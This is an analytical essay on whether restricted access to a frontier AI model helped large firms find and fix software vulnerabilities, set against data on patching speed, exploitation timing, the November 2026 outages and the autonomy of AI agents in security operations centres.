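In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave some large companies access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, while others had to wait and some could not get it at all. Economists call this a natural experiment because someone other than the researcher decided who got access. It is a better test than Anthropic's count of open-source flaws, which has no comparison group and so cannot show what would have happened without its models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses this natural experiment to estimate how access affected the number of flaws that firms disclosed, how quickly they fixed them, and how often attackers exploited them.

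### Who got the model

Anthropic named twelve launch partners on 7 April: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Many of the partners had already had the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations, and IBM joined in May. Members could use the model to search their own software and open-source code, with up to $100 million of free use between them. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

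Anthropic picked partners whose software much of the economy depends on, so the selection was not random. Chinese and Russian companies could not join because Anthropic's terms already barred them. It did not offer its services in China or Russia, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies majority-owned from those countries, wherever they operate. This extension came seven months before the launch, so it was not a response to anything these firms did about security that spring.

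### How the comparison works

Suppose a firm with access published 30 flaws a month before the launch and 90 a month afterwards. It would be tempting to credit the model with tripling its disclosures. But a firm without access went from 10 to 15 over the same months, perhaps because everybody was looking harder for flaws. If the first firm would also have grown by half without the model, it would have reached 45. It published 90, so access doubled its disclosures:

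(90 / 30) ÷ (15 / 10) = 2

This method is called difference-in-differences. Mosk uses logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction of one group's change from the other's. The two groups can differ greatly in size, but the method assumes that they would have grown at the same percentage rate without the model. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they can only check whether the groups grew at similar rates beforehand and look for anything else that might have made their growth differ.

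Mosk compared the 13 named organisations with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. The two groups showed no clear difference in trend before February. Mosk also repeated the analysis with the launch date set a year earlier and, as expected, found no effect.

### Disclosures more than doubled

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms. They had published an average of 29 flaws a month per firm before the launch, so Mosk estimates that each firm published about 36 more a month. The estimate is rough because there were only 13 firms, and the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 40% to 240%. But the result held when Mosk left out each firm in turn, so no single firm produced it.

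The actual average rose much more, from 29 flaws a month to 116. Mosk's main method gives each firm the same weight, so JPMorganChase, which published no flaws before or after, counts as much as Microsoft. A second calculation, which gives more weight to firms that publish more, implies a rise of about 210%. Most of the growth came from a few very large software makers, while CrowdStrike still published almost none. Between June and September, Google published 671 flaws a month, up from 70 before the launch, and Microsoft published 592, up from 100.

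High-impact flaws rose by about 150%, the largest increase of any type. "High-impact" means only that a flaw could do more damage than the median one, and half of the Glasswing firms' flaws already met that standard. But flaws that an attacker could use over a network without a login also doubled. The model found both memory errors that are easy to notice because they crash a program and flaws that take an understanding of what the software is supposed to do to find, such as a missing permission check. The two kinds rose by about the same amount.

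Epoch AI (2026) found a similar pattern with a simpler count. It recorded about 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 large software organisations in July, five times the record before the Mythos announcement. This count is not independent of Mosk's, because both use the same public records and cover many of the same organisations. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the rise was due to access.

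### Whether Mythos caused the rise

Glasswing members also got free use of the model and a strong reason to look for flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) argues that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if firms had spent as much on the search. Cloudflare, which joined the programme after the launch, ran other frontier models on its code with the same harness, and they found a fair number of the same bugs. Those models usually failed to prove that an attacker could exploit the bugs, while Mythos Preview often succeeded. Its advantage may therefore come as much from saving people the work of checking reports as from finding more flaws.

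From February, firms outside China and Russia could also use Claude Opus 4.6. When Mosk separates the two periods, the rise that began with Mythos Preview's launch shrinks from 120% to about 63%, on top of a rise of about 57% that began in February. The split is imprecise because it attributes March to Opus, although some partners already had Mythos Preview that month. Members also received a successor, Mythos 5, in June. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that the US government had that model switched off for about two weeks, then allowed roughly 100 vetted American organisations, mostly from Glasswing, to use it again. The study therefore measures the effect of membership in the programme, with several models and a large budget, rather than the effect of one model.

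A bigger problem for the headline figure is that outsiders found more of the extra flaws than the firms' own teams did. The teams' published finds rose eightfold, from about 4 a month to 32, which is the best evidence in the study that access mattered. But reports from outsiders tripled, from 18 to 54. Nobody knows who found the rest. Some of the outsiders may have had Mythos, since Google's researchers can report flaws in Microsoft's products. Yet finds by individuals with no known employer also tripled, and these people had to use publicly available models. If they were searching American products harder than Chinese ones, the 120% includes some of their work, which had little to do with Glasswing.

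### Whether Chinese firms are a fair comparison

Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. It also bars researchers from publishing details before a fix exists and restricts what they can tell foreigners. As long as these rules stayed the same, they do not bias the comparison, because the method compares changes in disclosures rather than levels. But if China had tightened them after the launch, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, and the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison.

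Mosk looked for signs that the Chinese authorities had held flaws back and found none. Chinese companies published more of their own flaws after the launch, about 62 a month compared with 46 before. Researchers can also publish a flaw in a Chinese product through an independent body without the company's help. The share published this way should have risen if the authorities had held flaws back, but it hardly changed. Public data cannot reveal flaws that the state kept out of every database.

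The Chinese firms are much smaller, though, and two makers of cheap routers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for a large part of their flaws. When Mosk used only the 27 best-known Chinese technology companies, the estimated effect fell to about 90%. Chinese firms also credited their own teams with finding only 0.2% of their flaws before the launch, compared with 13% at the Glasswing firms. A Chinese company that used a domestic model to find its own flaws and fixed them quietly might not appear in the data.

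Chinese firms did have domestic models. Mosk argues that these were far behind, based partly on GLM-5.2 doing much worse than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but that benchmark does not test finding flaws. SecureWorld reported in a headline that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at finding bugs. Epoch AI notes that none of the benchmarks still hard enough to separate the best models measures that skill alone. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, and the Glasswing firms' lead grew afterwards, so either the model was not as good as the headline suggests or Chinese firms were not yet using it much.

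### A second comparison with mixed-up groups

Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies from outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five American banks. These companies resemble the Glasswing firms more closely, but some may have joined in the June expansion, so the comparison stops at the end of May. It shows a rise of about 40%. The shorter period probably explains part of the difference from 120%, since the gap between Glasswing and Chinese firms was also smaller in April and May than later.

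The larger problem is that several of the 26 had the model all along. *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported on 10 April that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing it. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (techpartner.news) quotes Morgan Stanley's chief executive confirming this. The banks make little difference because they publish no flaws.

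Oracle published 28 flaws a month before the launch, 67 in April and May, and 719 from June to September, more than Google or Microsoft. It has confirmed that it had Mythos Preview, and its updates from April onwards fixed flaws that the model helped find. If Oracle had the model in April, then Mosk counted some of the model's effect as growth that would have happened anyway, and the 40% estimate is too low. The Chinese firms are less similar to the Glasswing firms, but nobody doubts that they lacked access.

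### Repair did not slow, as far as anyone can see

If the Glasswing firms had found more flaws than they could fix, each fix should have taken longer. Mosk tested this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and records when it told the maker about each flaw and when a fix came out. Relative to other companies, the Glasswing firms fixed these flaws at least as fast as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, which had no access to Mythos, also passed on the Glasswing firms' fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day.

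Before they had Claude Mythos, the firms fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days. The test includes only flaws that have been fixed and published, so a flaw that has sat in a company's queue since April is left out rather than counted as slow.

Anthropic says that by 22 May, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws and had not yet disclosed most of them. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month, of all severities, from the 13 firms. The difference is large enough that Mosk accepts that repair may be the bottleneck for undisclosed flaws, though it doesn't measure a backlog because the two figures cover different groups.

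The study also has no data on deployment. That spring, Palo Alto Networks released a security product with five times the usual number of patches, but it protected only the customers who installed it.

### Where outside researchers went

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws in their products. Once a company can search its own code with a strong model, outsiders may find fewer flaws to report. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had reported at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, compared with researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China, and were just as likely to remain active.

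The other companies benefited by gaining experienced researchers without having Mythos themselves. Reports from outsiders to Glasswing firms still tripled, because newcomers arrived in large numbers as the regulars drifted away. The drift may also have started earlier, since Mosk's monthly figures were already moving in that direction during 2025. Researchers picked for a busy 2024 would also tend to have quieter years afterwards regardless. For a typical regular, the change amounts to about one fewer flaw in Glasswing code every two years.

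### Fewer attacks, or the same attacks among more flaws

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share could have fallen because attackers exploited fewer flaws or because more flaws were published.

| | Flaws disclosed | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
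|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| After, if firms add only flaws that attackers ignore | 2,800 | 14 | 0.5% |
| After, if firms fix nine flaws before attackers reach them | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |

In these invented numbers, attacks fall only in the last row. In the middle row, attackers succeed as often as before, and the share drops because the firms published more flaws. The Glasswing firms' real disclosures quadrupled, which is enough to explain the whole fall.

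To address this problem, Mosk counts exploited flaws as well as measuring their share. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk concludes that the lower share "reflects dilution", as in the middle row.

The count is also too small to prove that nothing changed. It compares the Glasswing firms with the second group, which includes Oracle, and covers only flaws published up to May. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of two-thirds to a rise of nearly two-fifths in exploitation within three months. They don't rule out a doubling of exploitation within one month, although Mosk says that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks.

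Zero-days, the flaws that attackers are already using when they become public, should give the clearest sign of whether defenders are finding flaws before attackers do. If defenders were succeeding, the number of zero-days should have fallen, but it stayed at about four a month. Zero-days did fall by about 70% as a share of the Glasswing firms' flaws, relative to the Chinese firms. But companies often learn of a zero-day by catching somebody using it, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code usually has no known use by attackers. Adding thousands of these model-found flaws lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

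That number may yet fall. Attackers probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the firms had the model. They also used only four a month, so even a large drop would take more than half a year to detect. Mosk's abstract says that AI helped defenders fix more flaws before attackers exploited them, but the paper's analysis supports only the weaker claim that the firms fixed many flaws that attackers were not using and might never have found.

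It is still reassuring that publishing so many flaws did not set off an obvious wave of attacks. A widely used scoring system rated these flaws about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones. Compared with the second group, the number with publicly available exploit code also rose roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers had limited time and picked the most profitable targets. The same experiment might turn out differently a year later, because AI agents could loosen that limit and the study mostly covers the months before the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise in September.

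### Why large vendors look better than open-source projects

Mosk found that large firms fixed flaws as fast as before, while open-source maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Part of this contrast comes from how the flaws are counted. If a company finds 1,000 flaws and fixes 100, Mosk's data would include only the 100 it fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard would show a fix rate of 10%. Nobody publishes how many flaws Microsoft or Google has found but not yet fixed, so outsiders can't calculate their equivalent of the 12%.

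The rest of the contrast is probably real. A company that searches its own code decides when to start, how much to scan and what to fix first. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its repositories and found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to Anthropic. Its staff could sort them without waiting for a stranger to answer an email or arguing about whether a bug counts as a vulnerability. When Cloudflare let models write patches, though, a few fixed the original bug and quietly broke something else. This was also the most common error in Team Atlanta's tests. Cloudflare employs people to deal with such problems, while the volunteers who maintain Packhorse would have to do it in the evening, on top of handling reports they may not have asked for.

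Paid staff seem to matter more than whether the code is open. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla, which makes it, has professional security engineers who found and fixed 271 flaws in a single release while testing Mythos Preview. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, had access from the start, yet its monthly disclosures barely rose. Mosk credits it with only about 9 flaws a month before the launch, a tiny part of open-source software, so this one case is weak evidence, but it does suggest that access to the model was not enough by itself.

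Anthropic has helped open source mostly by giving it access to its models. Project Glasswing began with up to $100 million in credits for all its members and $4 million in donations. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) welcomed this for the Linux Foundation, expecting the models to reduce maintainers' work by writing usable patches as well as finding flaws. In August, Anthropic announced another $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Groups that help maintainers can use these credits to check reports and draft fixes, which should save some time, but they can't use them to pay volunteers to review the results.

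## How fast organisations install patches and how fast attackers use flaws

The Glasswing firms apparently kept up with writing fixes, but their customers still had to install them. Dumitraș (2015), in *Impact of Shared Code on Vulnerability Patching*, suggested that the race to install a patch before attackers use the flaw might affect security more than the better-known race to write the patch. Companies that scan their customers' machines for missing patches have a lot of data on how fast those customers install them, and other companies record when attackers first use each flaw.

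### Why installation is slow

The hospital can't patch Packhorse until it knows it has Packhorse. The supplier built Packhorse into a records system that the hospital bought, so the name isn't on any invoice. A large organisation may also have machines that somebody set up for a project and forgot. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) compares types of software by the share of machines that still lacked the patch for a flaw in the KEV catalogue, CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited. Development tools had the highest share. Programmers often install these tools themselves, so the central inventory may not include them.

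Once the supplier delivers the fix, staff have to check whether it breaks anything and then stop the system to install it. Virtualisation software, which lets one physical server run many separate systems, came second in Tenable's comparison. Patching it can mean stopping or moving every system on the server. In nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines lacked the fix.

Some machines can't be patched. A hospital scanner may work well on an operating system whose maker stopped issuing fixes years ago, and replacing the scanner could cost more than the IT department's annual budget. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with such ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws. The hospital can disconnect the scanner from the network, but staff would then have to carry the images to the doctors.

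Slow patching is not new. An older study, Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2*, found that some firms fixed half of their flaws within a month, while others took nearly a year to do so. The median time to fix a flaw was 90 days.

### What Verizon found

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, with data from almost a hundred contributors. Excluding breaches that resulted from employees' errors or misuse, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of cases. Exploitation was the most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords (13%), which had previously ranked first. Google's security company Mandiant found almost the same share (32%) in its own investigations, where exploitation had ranked first for six years. The change in Verizon's ranking may therefore partly reflect which cases its contributors see.

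Organisations fully fixed 26% of the KEV flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had about 50% more KEV flaws to fix. The patching data come from more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop.

The 43-day median presumably covers only the 26% of flaws that organisations fully fixed, so it makes patching look faster than it was. If they never fully fixed the other 74%, the median over all the flaws can't be 43 days.

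"Fully" is also a strict standard. If Packhorse is on 200 of the hospital's computers and staff patch 199, Verizon counts the flaw as unfixed. That is reasonable if the last computer is the one connected to the internet, but too strict if it is a spare locked in storage. Qualys, which supplied much of the patching data, counts each flaw on each machine separately. Most machines are easier to patch than the last one, which probably explains why Qualys reports a median of only nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it.

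### Reading a survival curve

Medical researchers use survival curves to show the share of patients still alive over time after a diagnosis. In patching data, the curve shows the share of flaws still unpatched, with each flaw on each machine counted separately. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow* favours this method over a simple average of completed repairs, which leaves out every flaw still open. A company could therefore improve its average by ignoring its most difficult machines. A survival curve includes those machines, so it stays above zero until they are patched.

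The Qualys curve begins on the day CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of cases were still open at day 28 in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. The number of cases also grew, so the higher share does not necessarily mean that organisations slowed down.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases (one flaw on one machine) | 295.8 million | 527.3 million | +78% |
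| Share closed by day 28 | 73% | 65% | |
| Number closed by day 28 | 216 million | 343 million | +59% |
| Number open at day 28 | 80 million | 185 million | +131% |

Organisations closed 59% more cases within four weeks than they had a year earlier, but the number of cases grew by 78%. To keep the share left open at 27%, they would have needed to close about 385 million cases, 42 million more than they did.

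If CISA had listed Packhorse on day 50, two days after the first attack, the hospital, which finished on day 75, would have closed its case 25 days after the listing. The hospital was slower than the bank, but it would have been faster than more than a third of the cases in the Qualys data. About 9% of the Qualys cases, some 47 million, seemed unlikely to close soon.

Some of the growth may have come from Qualys scanning more machines. New customers bring staff as well as unpatched computers, so 59% may overstate how much any one organisation's capacity grew. But Verizon's finding that the median organisation had 50% more flaws to fix suggests that much of the extra load was real. The number of cases also overstates the amount of work, because one update often fixes several flaws.

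Abbasi draws a stronger conclusion than the data support. Verizon had suggested that the figures might be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that depends on human approval. Abbasi adds that no gradual investment in staff, tools or process could close the gap. But the share closed on time had improved in each of the two years before 2025, and the number closed rose by more than half in 2025, which doesn't look like a process at a fixed limit. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (Qualys, 2026) calls automation at machine speed "the only response the threat environment still permits", and Qualys sells software for managing and automating patches. Automation may well help, but the survival curve can't show that nothing else would.

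### How an average can be negative

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the mean time to exploit fell to an estimated minus seven days in 2025. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch. For each of n exploited flaws, it takes the date of the first known attack and subtracts the date of the patch, then averages the results:

mean time to exploit = sum of (first attack − patch release) / n

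Flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed add negative numbers to the mean, and a few large ones can outweigh many small positive ones. Suppose attackers exploited eight flaws five days after the patch and two flaws 55 days before it. The mean is (8 × 5 − 2 × 55) / 10, or minus seven days, but the median is plus five days.

Kutscher takes the negative mean as a sign that attackers now "routinely" strike before a patch is out. That may be true, but the mean alone doesn't establish it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a series that starts at 63 days in 2018, and the mean doesn't show why the figure has fallen so far since then. Attackers might be studying patches faster, or zero-days might make up more of the flaws they use. In the example, the mean would have been minus one if only one of the ten flaws had been a zero-day.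 A second zero-day lowers it to minus seven, even though nobody exploits a patch any faster.

An organisation can't patch a zero-day until a fix exists, so it needs layers of defence and a SOC that notices intruders. The measure records only the first attack on a flaw, and patching can still prevent later ones. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the fix came out in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. Prompt patching might have protected the later victims.

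The average also leaves out nearly all flaws, because nobody has exploited them. Attackers need a flaw that they can reach from outside and exploit reliably, in software that many worthwhile victims run, and once they have one they have little reason to look for another. Cyentia's older study found that only 5% of published flaws were both present in real organisations and known to be exploited. Mandiant's figure therefore does not mean that attackers will have used the next flaw a week before its patch.

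### VulnCheck's count

VulnCheck measures time to exploitation from when a flaw's CVE record appears, and keeps its own, longer list of exploited flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) help to explain why exploitation became faster even though a smaller share of flaws was under attack from the start.

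| First known attack | 2025 (12 months) | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

In six months, attackers started using almost as many flaws in the month after publication as in all of 2025. The rise is too large to be chance, and a rise in that period is what one would expect if attackers were turning patches into exploits faster. But a third of the flaws were in website management tools, mostly WordPress add-ons, so the pattern may partly reflect what specialists in that field report. Garrity also finds that the total exploited within 31 days, including flaws attacked on the first day, was roughly 200, about the same as in comparable periods of 2024 (196) and 2025 (194), so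 the balance between first-day and later attacks may have changed more than the total.

The table is also somewhat reassuring for organisations that patch at a moderate pace. For 61% of the flaws in the first half of 2026, the first known attack came more than a month after publication. If a patch for one of these flaws was available at publication, anyone who installed it within 31 days was protected before the first known attack. The hospital, which took 30 days to install the Packhorse fix, would have been just in time.

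VulnCheck's start and end dates are both inexact. The start date is when the CVE record is published. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), Garrity acknowledges that this is an imperfect marker of when people learn about a flaw. If a company publishes an advisory on Monday, attackers strike on Tuesday and the CVE record appears on Wednesday, the flaw looks like a zero-day although users had a day's warning. The end date is that of the earliest evidence of an attack anyone has found, so the first attack may have come sooner.

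Different definitions of time to exploitation can produce very different figures for the same year. For 2025, Mandiant gives minus seven days and VulnCheck 120. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of 5 days and a mean of 28.5 for the time until a flaw enters the KEV catalogue. Rapid7 appears to count only serious, recently published flaws, while VulnCheck includes flaws that attackers first used after four years or more, 111 of them in 2025. Comparing Mandiant's figure for one year with VulnCheck's for another could make exploitation appear to speed up or slow down by months.

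Counts of exploited flaws for the first half of 2026 vary too. VulnCheck lists 495, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 239 and puts CISA's total at 82. VulnCheck runs decoy machines to attract attackers and saw them exploit 61 of the 495 flaws on those machines. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. VulnCheck and Flashpoint both sell their data and benefit from pointing out how much CISA misses, but attacks on a company's own decoys are fairly direct evidence of exploitation. The Verizon and Qualys figures use CISA's list, so they leave out some flaws that attackers are using.

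### More flaws, but not proportionally more attacks

VulnCheck found that the number of newly published flaws rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. This ratio isn't the share of new flaws that attackers used, because the exploited flaws include old ones. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that people found with the help of AI, so these flaws seem to be about as dangerous as any others.

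An organisation that tries to install every patch therefore faced up to 45% more flaws than six months earlier, while one that deals only with flaws under attack faced about 10% more. Waiting for proof of an attack is risky because the organisation could be the first victim. But sorting flaws by danger can save a lot of work, and AI makes that sorting more valuable by adding many flaws that attackers ignore.

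Rapid7 (2026) found a steeper rise in attacks, with newly exploited flaws up by as much as 40% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. Disclosures of high- and critical-severity flaws grew faster, doubling to 8,539 over the same period. VulnCheck (2026) tracked 16.5% more flaws with public exploit code in 2025, but this does not necessarily mean more attacks, because much of the growth came from AI-written code, some of which did not work.

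### What the 2025 figures can't show about AI

Verizon says its data runs from October 2024 to November 2025, while Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the period as November 2024 to October 2025. Mandiant's investigations cover 2025. All of this data was collected before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview in April. The reports therefore can't measure the effect of the strongest models, though commentators often cite them as evidence of it. They show that organisations were already falling behind before those models existed.

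Spies used Claude Code in September 2025, and Verizon found that attackers used AI that year to help them choose targets, break in and write malicious software. Most of that software duplicated what existing tools already did, and less than 2.5% of the cases involved uncommon techniques. Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on slow patching than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI.

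Attackers can also speed up without AI. Mandiant found that the median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and another taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the initial attack, so the second group can take over almost immediately.

VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 are closer to the period that matters, but most attackers still lacked the best tools then. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, GLM-5.2 came out in June, and ARTEX only appeared in July. The autumn would be a much better test, but Mosk's data on large firms end in September, and the NCSC's report of a rise in AI-assisted attacks in November gives no figures for patching or time to exploit. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*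 (Starks, 2026) reports that American officials told Congress on 18 November that they had seen no sign of adversaries taking advantage of the time patching takes. That is mildly reassuring, but the intrusions at Anthropic's unwitting victims show that a break-in can go unnoticed for a long time.

VulnCheck published its 2025 figures in January 2026 and Verizon published its own in May, so comparable data for the autumn will probably not be available until 2027. If agents are turning patches into exploits on a large scale, the number of flaws first attacked within a month of publication should rise well above 75 per half-year.

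### Three days for the most dangerous flaws

Without waiting for that evidence, CISA (2026) issued a directive, BOD 26-04, on 10 June 2026 that changed how quickly US federal agencies must patch. CISA also warned that AI might further shorten the time between a patch's release and attackers' use of the flaw. Under the earlier rules, agencies usually had two or three weeks to fix a KEV flaw, though CISA occasionally allowed only one or three days, according to runZero.

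The new deadlines depend on whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it would give them. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four conditions and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. They may put off fixing less dangerous flaws. The directive binds only federal agencies, but FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December.

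The strictest deadline, three days, is much shorter than Verizon's median of 43, although it covers far fewer flaws. It also can't protect the first victim, because a flaw enters CISA's KEV catalogue only after somebody has exploited it. The required check for intruders deals with part of that problem. The rest depends on how many of the flaws used in real attacks are in the catalogue, and evidence from VulnCheck's decoys suggests that it misses many.

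### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations lost important systems between 11 and 17 November. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the explanations.

| Date | Organisation | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer |
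| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, according to the agency; patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

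The NSA outage has the clearest link to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after staff patched flaws in the programming language PHP, some systems did "not come back up". Wiz had used AI to find serious flaws in PHP. The patches came out on 21 October, and the NSA was apparently still installing them 27 days later. The classified communications network seemed to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

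The evidence is weaker for the other outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a report that banks also blamed hurried fixes for flaws found by AI. Starks quotes Senator Mark Warner making a similar argument about the outages in general. At the hearing on 18 November, officials repeatedly cited patching as a cause but did not attribute the patches to AI, and Clayton called the incidents unrelated. The incidents could be unrelated and still result from a rush to patch, because several organisations could have made separate mistakes under the same pressure. But Microsoft's defect dated from the summer, the company has not said what the fix was for, and nobody has publicly identified a security patch behind the aviation failure, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours.

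*Outages keep piling up* (Whittaker, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, that these organisations are now suffering from decades of technical debt and underinvestment. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since old, neglected systems are the most likely to fail when somebody patches them in a hurry.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports warnings from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the flaw. Suppose an untested patch has a 5% chance of causing an outage that would cost the hospital £1 million. Skipping the tests then costs £50,000 on average. Suppose also that testing takes two weeks and a successful attack would cost £5 million. The hospital should skip the tests if the chance of such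 an attack during those two weeks is above 1%:

chance of attack × £5 million > 5% × £1 million

A flaw that criminals are already using, on an exposed system, might well pass that threshold. Most flaws would fall far below it, because attackers never use them. AI agents that quickly turn patches into exploits would push more flaws past the threshold, so the hospital would rush more patches. Even if its staff were just as careful, it could expect one outage every five years if it rushed four patches a year, and one every year if it rushed twenty.

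The hospital can still patch quickly if it installs the patch on one ward's computers first and keeps the old version ready to restore. A bad patch will then inconvenience one ward for an hour or two instead of stopping the whole hospital.

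## What happens when a security team adopts AI agents

A hospital that takes 30 days to install a patch has to rely on detecting and stopping intruders in the meantime. Its security operations centre (SOC) does this work, or a supplier does if the hospital is too small to run one. AI agents can already do part of it. How much freedom they should have depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do, which varies a lot between steps.

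### From an alert to recovery

Suppose an intruder attacks the hospital through Packhorse on day 48. The monitoring software raises an alert because the records server has started a program it has never run before. An analyst first decides whether to close the alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation. The investigator then has to find out which account started the program and whether other machines have run it too. To contain the attack, staff might disconnect the server or lock the account. To recover, they remove whatever the intruder left behind, restore damaged data from backups and bring the server back online.

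At each step an agent can advise, act once a person has approved, or act alone.

| Step | Advises | Acts after approval | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Ranks the alerts, and people open them all | Proposes which to close | Closes alerts that nobody else has read |
| Investigation | Suggests what to look up | Runs the searches a person agrees to | Searches the logs and writes a report |
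| Containment | Recommends disconnecting a machine | Disconnects it when a person agrees | Disconnects it at once |
| Recovery | Drafts a plan | Restores systems when a person agrees | Wipes and restores machines |

Investigation is the safest step to hand over completely, because searching logs changes nothing. Sorting alerts is riskier, even though the agent only closes a ticket. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review. If the alert was real, the attack continues and nobody learns of the mistake. A mistaken containment is more disruptive, but ward staff will phone about it within minutes. Recovery can do the most lasting harm, because an agent that wipes the wrong machine may destroy patients' records and the evidence of how the intruder got in.

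### Ten attacks among 10,000 alerts

Analysts in a security operations center (SOC) process tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to Tsegai and colleagues, and only a negligible fraction are real intrusions. Suppose a SOC gets 10,000 alerts a day, each about a different machine, and 10 of them are real attacks. Its AI agent catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other alerts.

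| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 |
| Closed | 0.5 | 9,890.1 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |

If the agent acts alone, it isolates nine or ten attacked machines a day and 100 healthy ones. Fewer than 9% of its isolations are right, although it is wrong about only 1% of all alerts. Harmless alerts outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are attacks. Detecting more attacks would hardly help, because even if the agent caught all ten, only 9.1% of its isolations would be right.

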